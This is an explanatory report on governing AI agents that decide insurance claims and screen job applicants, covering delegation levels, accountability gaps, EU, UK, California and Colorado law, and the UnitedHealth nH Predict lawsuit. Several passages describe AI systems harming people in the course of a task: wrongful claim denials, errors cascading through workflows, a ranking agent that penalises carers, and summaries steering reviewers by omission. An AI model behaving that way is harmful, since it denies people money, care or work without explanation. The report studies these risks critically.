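# Governing AI agents that decide insurance claims, hiring, disputes and budgets

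## The agents, their decisions and the accountability gaps

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and records, with limited human direction. Organisations now use or are testing such agents on questions that clerks and officials used to settle: whether an insurer pays a claim, who gets a job interview, which side wins a dispute, and how a department divides its budget. Each of these is a consequential decision, meaning one that gives, refuses or materially changes a person's access to money, work, care or a legal remedy. A consequential decision that goes against the person, such as a denied claim or a rejected application, is an adverse outcome. Governing an agent largely means making sure that somebody can explain an adverse outcome and correct it if it was wrong.

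### One claim, start to finish

The German insurer Allianz launched an agent system called Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims for food that spoils during power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an imaginary customer, Laura, through the claims process. A storm cuts the power to her house in Adelaide for 20 hours, and she files an online claim for AUD 250 of ruined food.

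A planner agent starts the workflow, and a cyber agent oversees data security. A coverage agent checks that Laura's policy covers food spoilage in severe weather. A weather agent looks for a weather event that matches the claim, a fraud agent checks for signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the amount. Finally, an audit agent summarizes the other agents' conclusions for an employee, who decides on the payment. The claim reaches the employee less than five minutes after it is filed. Claims like this could previously wait four days or more because staff were busy with serious storm damage.

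Some insurers' AI agents also carry out the decisions they make. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants* describes systems that extract information from emails and scanned forms, apply policy rules and send exceptions to human adjusters. In many cases, these systems can also trigger a payment, a request for more documents or a notice to the customer.

An insurer could instead handle Laura's claim with a fixed rule to pay any food claim under AUD 500 if the address lost power for more than twelve hours. A person wrote that rule, anyone can read it, and the same facts always give the same answer. A scoring model takes a set list of fields and returns a number, such as a probability of fraud, using a formula that a computer fitted to past claims. The formula may be hard to explain, but the model only produces the score, and a person decides what happens to a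 claim that scores 0.7.

An agent runs in a loop. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) surveys agents that run on large language models (the kind of model behind chatbots) and writes a single step as y = a(C). C is the context, which is everything the agent has to work with at that step, including the claim form, its instructions and the results so far. The action a might be reasoning, a call to an outside tool or a check on earlier work, and y is the output. A second operation then adds y to the context, and the loop repeats until the agent meets a stopping condition. In Laura's case, the weather lookup is an action and the storm record is its output. Every later step builds on that record once it is in the context.

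So nobody can fully reconstruct a recommendation from the claim form and the final answer; they need the steps in between. Mistakes also travel. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, made this point to US state insurance regulators in August 2026. According to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), he warned that one error by an agent can trigger others and move through a workflow before a person can intervene. (The NAIC is the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which the state regulators coordinate.)

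The border between an agent and ordinary automation is not sharp. From Allianz's description, Nemo seems to run much the same checks on every claim, and a sceptic could call it a conventional workflow with language models doing the individual jobs. The distinction matters less for governance than it might seem. Imsirovic told the regulators that labels such as "predictive" and "agentic" do not indicate how much is at stake, and that how a system is used reveals more.

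### How much the organisation hands over

The same technology can leave almost everything to a person or almost nothing. Applied to a claim like Laura's, the degrees of delegation look like this:

| Degree | What the agent produces | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises | An account of the claim, the policy and the weather record | Weighs the material and decides |
| Ranks | A queue of claims, sorted by urgency or suspicion | Chooses how far down the queue to go, and decides each claim |
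| Recommends | "Pay AUD 250", with reasons | Accepts or changes the recommendation before anything happens |
| Decides subject to review | A decision that takes effect unless someone steps in | Checks some or all decisions and can reverse them |
| Decides alone | The decision, and the payment or letter | Nothing, unless the customer complains |

Ranking is often a mild form of delegation for claims, as this table suggests, but in hiring it can come close to deciding alone. If an employer has 2,000 applications and 20 interview slots, no recruiter will open the file of the applicant ranked 1,500th. An agent that only makes recommendations also comes close to deciding alone when reviewers approve them without looking. Some laws on automated decisions apply only above a certain degree of delegation, so organisations have a reason to understate how much their agents decide.

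Allianz uses two of these degrees. Maria Janssen, an executive at Allianz Services, says of Nemo, the company's Australian system, "By design, payout decisions are never automated." But Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 with no human step, and routed cases to staff when the system was uncertain. That later account emphasizes that Nemo's potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. The two descriptions of Nemo are compatible, but neither shows whether employees check payments as carefully as refusals.

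Organizations commonly let an agent approve requests but leave denials to people. One US health insurer told regulators that its model was used to approve requests automatically or send them to a person, and "NOT to deny authorizations". This protects people from the worst error, a wrongful denial by the agent. The agent can still harm those it declines to approve, because they wait longer and their reviewer may know that it did not approve them.

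Besides autonomy, Imsirovic would look at how important the decision is, whether the company can explain a particular result, how quickly the system can change, and how far the insurer depends on outside suppliers. He reserves the strictest controls for agents that combine autonomy with important consumer or financial outcomes, such as those that route and pay claims.

### How far insurers and employers have gone

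Regulators have gathered some of the best figures on AI use because they can require companies to answer. Sixteen US states surveyed 93 health insurers, with replies due in January 2025, and NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* reports that 84% of them used AI in some form. Some insurers used it for prior authorization, which requires the insurer to approve coverage of a treatment before the patient receives it. Of 76 companies selling individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review these requests for approval, and 29 of those had it in production. Nine were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for denial, and four of those had it in production.

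The states also asked the health insurers what share of their AI processes ran without human intervention. Of 84 answers, 54 were zero, 21 were 5% and two were 75%. One company objected to the question, asking, "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?" The objection was fair, because 5% could mean a few spelling corrections or many refusals. The survey gives a fair picture of automation in early 2025 but a poor one of agents, partly because it defined AI broadly enough to include generalised linear models, a statistical tool that insurers have used for decades.

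Evidence on agents specifically is thin. Imsirovic told the regulators in August 2026 that insurers' agentic AI was still mostly in early pilots, and that most of the deployments he saw were in lower-stakes roles such as answering frequent questions. When he asks insurers about governance, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop, but he hears this mostly in conversation and has seen little documentation. This is one analyst's impression, and AM Best has no formal process for collecting such data, but it fits the one adoption figure available. Beinsure's *Sapiens Insurance AI Maturity Index* (2026) reports that 16% of insurers have adopted agentic AI, 87% call it a priority and 67% expect autonomous AI within three years. The last two figures are hopes, and Sapiens sells software to insurers.

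Broader surveys of AI adoption give conflicting results. Recamara (2026), in *AI now mainstream at North American insurers*, cites Moody's figures showing that two-thirds of North American insurers and brokers have AI in production across core operations. Three months earlier, Rodriguez (2026), in *Most P&C insurers remain stuck in the AI pilot stage*, reported that most property and casualty insurers were still at the pilot stage. Both may be right, since a company with one working fraud model and a dozen trials fits either description. Results also depend on the respondent's seniority. Insurance Business' *Insurance C-suites see far more AI progress than senior managers do* (2026) reports that, in a BlackRock survey of 463 insurance executives, there was a 22-point gap between how far top executives and the level below them think the technology has come. California's insurance department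 is still asking insurers how they use AI and what part outside vendors play, with answers due on 30 December 2026 (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026).

Agents are increasingly used to take actions, though how widely is less clear. Imsirovic cited a review of more than 177,000 agent tools that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, conducted with the Bank of England. Over 16 months, tools that change something in an outside system, rather than look things up, grew from about a quarter of usage to 65%.

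The numbers for hiring are larger and harder to trust. SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, found that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting, most often to write job postings, screen and match résumés, and schedule interviews. Hiring managers give much higher figures. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a poll of 1,000 hiring managers for the résumé company Resume Genius, in which 79% said their company uses AI somewhere in hiring and 35% said it screens or ranks applications. In a national survey reported in WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), 65% of hiring managers said AI automatically rejects applicants before any human reviews them.

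The lower figures deserve more weight, because it is hard to see how 65% of managers could have AI rejecting applicants when only 35% in the other poll have AI screening or ranking them at all. If the 65% figure were right, it would be normal for AI to decide alone in hiring, while health insurers still barely admit to letting it do so. None of these surveys distinguishes an agent from a simple keyword filter or counts the applicants.

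### The parties to one decision

A decision like Laura's involves up to five parties. The model maker trains the underlying AI model. The developer, called the "provider" in the EU's AI Act, builds or sells the agent. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent to make or prepare decisions, here the insurer. The reviewer examines a decision before or after it takes effect, and the affected person bears its consequences.

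One company can fill several of these roles. Allianz both developed and deploys Nemo, but in January 2026 it also announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic, which puts a separate model maker behind some of its systems. Of the 78 health insurers using AI in the state survey, only eight had developed it wholly in-house, and 65 relied on outside components or developers.

This weakens the deployer's control over its own decisions. A supplier's update can alter an agent's behaviour without any change by the insurer, and Imsirovic noted that helpful contract terms, such as testing rights and notice of important updates, can be hard to obtain. The chain can also extend beyond one supplier. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners, one of whom worried that a company's agent might deal with a third party's agent that in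 turn has access to a fourth or fifth party, without anyone's authorisation. Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, which sells governance software and stands to benefit from such worries, but this one is still reasonable.

### Where accountability fails

An accountability gap exists when a decision harms a person and nobody can be made to explain it, correct it or compensate the person. Suppose the weather agent matches Laura's address to the wrong weather station and finds no storm. The system recommends refusing her claim, and a claims handler with 200 open files confirms the refusal. Philosophers and social scientists have given three main accounts of what goes wrong in cases like this.

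In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". He argued that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and that neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can foresee what it will do once it has learned. He concluded that nobody is responsible for what it does, and that society must either give up such machines or live with the gap. This argument depends on whether responsibility requires foreseeing the particular error. No insurer could predict that Laura's address would fail, but it could predict that some addresses would and measure how many before launch. A company that puts a known error rate into service has chosen that error rate, which seems enough to hold it responsible.

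In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials, named the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996 and added three habits that make the problem worse: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting software firms own a product while disclaiming liability for it. This account fits the claims agent best. A supplier provided the station data, a developer connected it, a manager set the policy on refusals and the handler pressed the button, and each of them can reasonably explain their own part.

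Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone" (2019) describes a different failure, in which blame falls on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator of an automated system similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. The handler with 200 open files could easily end up taking the blame in the same way.

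Lawyers reply that they can always identify a legally responsible organisation. Laura has a contract with her insurer, and the insurer's choice of software does not change it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports the NAIC's position that insurers using AI remain responsible for complying with all insurance laws and consumer protection rules. According to Elsayed and Jones, regulators argue that the deployer should be responsible, not the model vendor.

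The reply is mostly right, though dividing liability among the companies is harder. It also leaves problems of proof, explanation and remedy. Laura knows whom to complain to, but she does not know that a weather station was the reason for the refusal, because the only explanation in the letter is that no qualifying event occurred. The insurer or its supplier holds the records that would show the mistake, and even with them she would be unlikely to sue over AUD 250. The same mismatch may also have led to refusals for everyone on her street, most of whom will never complain. Executives want such records too. Of the 370 whom Elsayed and Jones surveyed, 76.1% rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical. Holding the insurer responsible also does not protect the handler, whom it can still discipline after paying Laura.

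Whoever governs an agent like this one has to answer the following questions, in roughly this order:

1. Which general laws on automated decisions apply, given how much the agent decides?
2. What do the rules of the particular field add, for insurance claims, job applications, disputes or budgets?
3. Who answers for a wrong decision: the deployer, the developer or the model maker?
4. Which tests must the agent pass before anyone relies on it?
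5. Do reviewers have the authority, time and information to change an outcome?
6. How would anyone notice drift, a change over time in how the agent decides like cases?
7. What records does the agent leave, and who checks them against what standard?
8. How does an affected person appeal, and what happens to earlier decisions with the same fault?

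## Checking which general laws on automated decisions apply

General laws on automated decisions cover several sectors at once, and a deployer should check them before the special rules for insurance, hiring, disputes or public money. It needs to know whether each law applies to its kind of organisation, whether the law covers the field of the decision, and whether the agent does enough of the deciding. Lawmakers roughly agree on which fields to cover but differ widely on how much deciding is enough, so the same ranking tool can bring a full set of duties under Colorado's general law and none under California's.

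| Law | What brings an agent under it | Fields | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions based "solely" on automated processing | All | National data protection authorities; people can also sue | In force since May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, as reformed in 2025 | No "meaningful human involvement" | All | The UK's data protection regulator; people can also sue | Reform in force since February 2026 |
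| California privacy regulations | The agent replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making | Finance, housing, education, employment, health care | California Privacy Protection Agency and attorney general | Enacted; duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The agent's output "materially influences" the decision | The same five, plus insurance and essential government services | Attorney general only | Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027; caught up in a lawsuit |
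| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | The developer intends the agent for a use on the Act's list | Employment, education, credit, public benefits, life and health insurance pricing, courts and others | National market surveillance authorities | Act in force; these duties apply from 2 December 2027 |

### "Solely" automated: the GDPR and the UK reform

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online loan application and recruiting without human intervention. The right works as a ban unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A deployer that relies on contract or consent must still let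 the person reach a human and contest the outcome, and must explain the logic involved. Article 22 puts no separate duties on a developer that only sells the software.

In guidelines from 2018, EU data protection authorities called for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. They rejected a literal reading of "solely" automated, which would let a deployer avoid the law by adding one employee with an approve button.

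In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank then refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it gave only an outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision. If the court had accepted that argument, she would have been unable to get a full explanation from either company, because the bank did not know the formula and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision. So a developer that scores people for its customers can itself come under Article 22.

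The court did not define "strongly". The German court that referred the case had noted that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, which suggests that a practical measure is how often the final decision departs from the output. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, so a deployer should check the proposal's status.

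The UK has kept a similar threshold but places much lighter restrictions on most decisions that cross it. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no person had meaningful involvement in it, and the organisation must consider how far profiling produced the result. The near-ban now covers only decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For most others, an organisation may let an agent decide alone but must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

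### "Substantially replace": California

California's regulations apply to technology that processes personal information to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* explains that "substantially replace" means using the output to decide "without human involvement". To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls this definition a relatively high bar for a system to meet before the rules apply.

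An earlier draft by the CPPA, California's privacy agency, also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision, which would have included most ranking software. The state's chamber of commerce argued that the agency had exceeded its powers and that any right to opt out must cover only decisions made without human involvement (CalChamber, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom also urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, and the agency narrowed the definition.

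Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business is also exempt unless it has more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns over half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

A business covered by the rules must give notice before it collects the information the agent will use, explaining how the system works, what part a human plays, and what happens to people who opt out. It must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Employers need offer neither if the tool only assesses an applicant's ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The business must also assess the risks of using the technology for significant decisions. A developer that supplies the technology to other businesses may have to give them the facts they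 need for their own assessments.

### "Materially influence": Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers an agent only if its output is more than a "de minimis" (negligible) factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. An agent can be covered even if a person makes the final decision. Small businesses and nonprofits get no general exemption. Insurers that follow the state's insurance rules count as compliant for their insurance work.

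Developers must tell deployers what the system is for, what kinds of data trained it, where it fails and how to monitor it, and must notify them of important updates. Deployers must notify people before using the system, but a prominent public notice or a link near the transaction is enough. They must also keep records for three years. After an adverse outcome, they must give the person an explanation within 30 days, and the person has the right to correct data and ask for human review. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

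The reach of the test may depend on the attorney general's rules. The act requires rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January, the day the duties begin, but makes rules on the meaning of "materially influence" optional. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings for comment in August. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its effect is trifling, and being outweighed by other factors is not enough. Under Standard 2, it can be de minimis if independent information played a "significantly larger role". Under both, an output is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if it concerned the individual, if the decision-maker reviewed it or it screened what they saw, and if the outcome agreed with it. The deployer can then produce evidence to the contrary.

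*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that in October the department chose Standard 2 and kept the presumption. Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since it also applies when a careful reviewer independently reaches the same answer as the tool. That is true, and it will create some paperwork for careful employers. But the employer can rebut the presumption, and it is better able than the applicant to carry the burden because only the employer has records of what the reviewer read.

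CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked Colorado to presume the opposite, that the law does not cover general-purpose tools when a human retains full authority over the decision. Almost every recruiter formally retains that authority, so this would bring Colorado's test close to California's.

### The EU AI Act's list

Whether the EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk depends first on what its developer intends it to do. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, even if a person makes every final decision. It also includes deciding on public benefits, credit scoring, and helping courts or alternative dispute resolution bodies apply the law. For insurance, the list includes only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so it would not cover a property claim like Laura's.

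A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The Act applies this exception in four situations: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for unusual patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people, which means evaluating personal characteristics such as likely performance at work, cannot use the exception. A developer that claims the exception must document its reasoning.

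The high-risk duties are heavier than those in any other law covered here. A developer must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. A deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the workers and other people it affects. Public bodies and some private deployers, including those that score credit, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

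### One screening agent under every test

Suppose a large retailer receives 2,000 applications for 20 interview slots, from people in Berlin, Manchester, Los Angeles and Denver. It could use its screening agent in three ways:

- **(a) Rejects alone.** The agent picks 20 people and sends the other 1,980 a rejection.
- **(b) Ranks.** The agent ranks everyone, and a recruiter reads the top 60 applications and picks 20.
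- **(c) Only summarises.** The agent condenses each application to half a page, in order of arrival, and a recruiter reads all 2,000 summaries and decides.

| Law | (a) Rejects alone | (b) Ranks for a recruiter | (c) Only summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies | Probably applies to the 1,940 nobody reads | Escapes |
| UK reform | Applies, but permits it with safeguards | Probably applies to the 1,940 | Escapes |
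| California | Applies, perhaps without an opt-out | Probably applies to the 1,940; escapes for the 60 | Escapes |
| Colorado | Applies | Applies, unless the retailer rebuts the presumption | Escapes if the summary contains no score or inference |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | Probably escapes, unless it evaluates the applicants |

The laws differ most over version (b). A person plausibly makes the decision on the 60 applications the recruiter reads properly, which takes them outside California's rules and probably outside the two "solely" tests. For the applicant ranked 1,500th, the retailer could argue that its recruiter made one decision about the whole pool by choosing where to stop. That argument is weak in California, because the reviewer has to analyse the output along with other relevant information, and nobody analysed anything about that applicant. It is not much stronger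 under SCHUFA, because the ranking settled the result.

Version (b) is the standard case in Colorado. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) tells employers to expect the law to cover any tool that ranks or scores people. Under Standard 2, the retailer might still rebut the presumption for the 60 if it can show that the recruiter relied mainly on the applications, but it has no such evidence for the rest.

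Version (c) falls outside nearly all the rules covered here, though the rest of the GDPR and ordinary discrimination law still apply. A small change to its summaries could bring it back within those rules. If a summary adds "strong communicator, limited leadership potential", it evaluates the applicant, and the tool may become high-risk in the EU. Colorado's draft rules count any opinion or "non-objective conclusion" as an inference.

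### How a deployer could relabel its agent

The easiest way to disguise version (a) is to have an employee confirm the rejections. Confirming 1,980 of them at ten seconds each takes five and a half hours. Reading them for three minutes each would take 99 hours, which is most of the work the retailer bought the agent to avoid. National Law Review notes that a business can use these tools without triggering California's definition if there is enough human involvement, so Californian employers have a reason to describe these quick confirmations as review. The three-part test should stop them if somebody checks what the reviewer did.

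Version (b) is harder to detect when it is disguised as version (c). Colorado's statute excludes tools that an individual uses solely to "summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A vendor could call its ranking a list "organised by relevance" to claim this exclusion. Another clause limits a similar exclusion to systems that produce no score, ranking or recommendation that influences the outcome, and a court would probably read the two together. Even then, an agent can steer a recruiter by leaving information out of a summary, and neither clause addresses omissions.

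SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked Colorado for more leeway. It wants the state to accept that automatically selecting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. Even if every selected case gets a proper review, the people selected face the same disadvantages as patients whose requests a health insurer's model declines to approve.

Companies should not be able to avoid these laws by changing what they call their technology. After the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) deleted the term "AI" from its rules, a commenter worried that companies would describe their algorithms as "AI" and claim an exemption. The agency replied that the rules cover any technology that meets the definition. In the EU, an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants can take on the developer's duties, whatever the chatbot's maker intended.

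A manager who doubts that an agent only organises candidates can shuffle its list, or remove the adjectives from its summaries, and see whether the recruiter still picks the same people. If the picks change a lot, the agent is influencing the recruiter's decisions.

### Why Colorado replaced its 2024 act

Colorado's first attempt at a general law on automated decisions, SB 24-205, never took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* described it as the broadest AI measure any state had enacted. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 while complaining of a "complex compliance regime", then set up a working group to revise it. Efforts to amend it in 2025 failed, though legislators delayed its start to June 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the final push for its replacement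 to industry opposition and a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that a senator introduced the replacement on 1 May, that it passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and that Polis signed it on 14 May.

The replacement dropped the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It also raised the threshold for how large a role a system must play in a decision for the law to apply. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explains that the old "substantial factor" test required only that a system assist a decision and be able to alter it.

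Business groups had attacked the old act as unworkable. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, called its requirements "vague and amorphous mandates". Business groups also object to the new act. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (2026) that the act's definitions are broader than those of California or the GDPR, which is correct for the threshold. At the October hearing on the draft rules, technology and banking groups asked for more time to comply (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*), and the Chamber wants at least twelve months after the final rules. That request seems reasonable because companies may see the final rules only days before they have to follow them.

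Consumer advocates say the legislature conceded too much. The privacy research group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that many of the industries likely to use such systems are exempt and that people cannot sue under the act. In October EPIC told the attorney general that deployers could use parts of the draft rules to evade responsibility.

The advocates are right that the most important loss in the repeal is the duties that would have made a company look for problems before anyone was harmed. Much of what remains depends on a person noticing an adverse outcome and asking about it. Applicant 1,500 can ask for an explanation, but only somebody who examines all 2,000 rankings will see that the agent marks down everyone who took time off to care for a child. Discrimination law still applies, and the new act divides fault between developer and deployer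 in such cases, but the applicant would first need evidence of the pattern. California kept a risk assessment, despite its higher threshold.

### The xAI lawsuit and federal pressure

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026. xAI (2026) argued in its complaint that the 2024 act violated the First Amendment by forcing developers to make their systems express the state's preferred views. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later with an equal protection argument. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a joint request to pause enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine quotes the order, which also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. The attorney general may not act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a new request from xAI for an injunction.

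HR Dive (2026) reports that xAI had 28 days to file again after Colorado adopted new legislation or implementing rules. Davis Wright Tremaine counted from the new act and put the deadline at 11 June. In the latest account, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended. Yet Crenshaw's letter quotes the attorney general's office as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, which suggests that the office expects to enforce the new act. EPIC thinks the repeal may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, because it removed many of the provisions xAI challenged.

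For deployers, the pause does not delay the act, which still takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) says that date depends on the attorney general finishing the rules, but the statute's clause on dates contains no such condition. The pause matters more for applicants because only the attorney general can enforce the act's duties, and nobody can do so while the order lasts.

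The lawsuit is part of a wider federal campaign. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) traces it to a December 2025 executive order that created an AI Litigation Task Force, followed in March 2026 by a national legislative framework. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that the administration issued a further proposal against state AI laws in July, singling out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination even though the state had already repealed it.

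An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute. Congress could override state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. On 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still told privacy professionals to expect both Colorado's act and California's rules on 1 January.

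## Duties when an agent decides insurance claims

An insurer's duties depend on the type of cover, particularly in the United States, where federal law governs some health plans and state law governs others. If an agent recommends that an insurer stop paying for a patient's nursing home stay, the patient's protection depends on whether she has a private Medicare plan, a state-regulated policy or a plan that her employer funds itself.

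| US cover | Main limits on an agent | Who can act on a breach | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | The insurer must consider the individual patient, and a qualified professional must review medical denials | The federal Medicare agency; patients can appeal, and sometimes sue over the policy's own promises | In force |
| Traditional Medicare, in six pilot states | A licensed clinician must confirm refusals | The federal Medicare agency; patients and providers can appeal | Pilot began January 2026 |
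| State-regulated health policies | In California and a growing number of states, a clinician must make or review medical denials | State regulators | California's law in force since January 2025; others vary |
| Self-funded employer plans | The plan must give reasons and a fair review on appeal | US Department of Labor; patients can sue for benefits | In force |
| Property and motor | The insurer must investigate reasonably, settle fairly and explain refusals | State insurance departments; in most states customers can sue for bad faith | In force |

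### Medicare Advantage and the individual patient

Medicare is the federal health programme for Americans aged 65 and over and for some disabled people. About half of its members choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer to cover them. Since January 2024, a federal rule has specified that these insurers must judge medical necessity from the patient's own medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review the case.

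In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, said that Medicare Advantage plans may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage just because the predicted date has arrived. The plan must reassess the patient first. CMS later proposed further safeguards for AI in these plans but left them out of its April 2025 final rule.

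Compliance is hard to check from a single refusal, because an agent can read every clinical note and still recommend the predicted date each time. A regulator would need to find patients whose notes gave a good reason to depart from the prediction, and see whether the insurer departed from it.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The leading lawsuit on this question concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), UnitedHealthcare paid for his nursing home care from 1 July to 20 July, then decided that more days were "not medically necessary". He had been in physical therapy for about two and a half weeks, and his therapist's notes still recorded weakness and paralysis. His appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023.

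The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a tool made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then estimates how much care the patient will need and when they should go home. It is a prediction tool, not an agent, but an agent that reviews nursing home stays could easily use a tool like it.

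In their complaint, the patients allege that UnitedHealth let these estimates override their doctors. They say it set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and disciplined or fired employees who deviated from the projections. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target would leave almost no room for judgement if it applied to each patient, though it would leave more if it applied to an average over many patients. The patients also allege that staff refused to release nH Predict reports, calling them proprietary, and that winning an appeal led to another denial. Glennette Kell won her appeal on 27 September 2023, but UnitedHealth had sent a second denial the day before.

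UnitedHealth denies that the tool, nH Predict, makes coverage decisions, and no court has yet decided whether it does. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) quotes a company statement that the tool is "used as a guide" to help inform providers and families about the care a patient may need. When the patients asked who had developed it, the company objected that the question rested on the "faulty premise" that the tool makes coverage decisions.

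**The "90% error rate".** The complaint's best-known claim is that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate. Its basis is an allegation, made "upon information and belief", that patients who challenge denials get more than 90% of them reversed. Those patients are not a random sample. Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal, *o* the share of those appeals they win, and *u* the unknown share of unappealed denials that were also wrong. If every successful appeal reveals a wrong denial, the overall share of wrong denials is:

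*e = ao + (1 − a)u*

Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, cites figures showing that about 12% of denials across Medicare Advantage in 2023 were appealed and just over 80% of those appeals succeeded. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be anything from about 10% to about 98%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the true share lower than the appeal results suggest. But very ill people may abandon strong cases.

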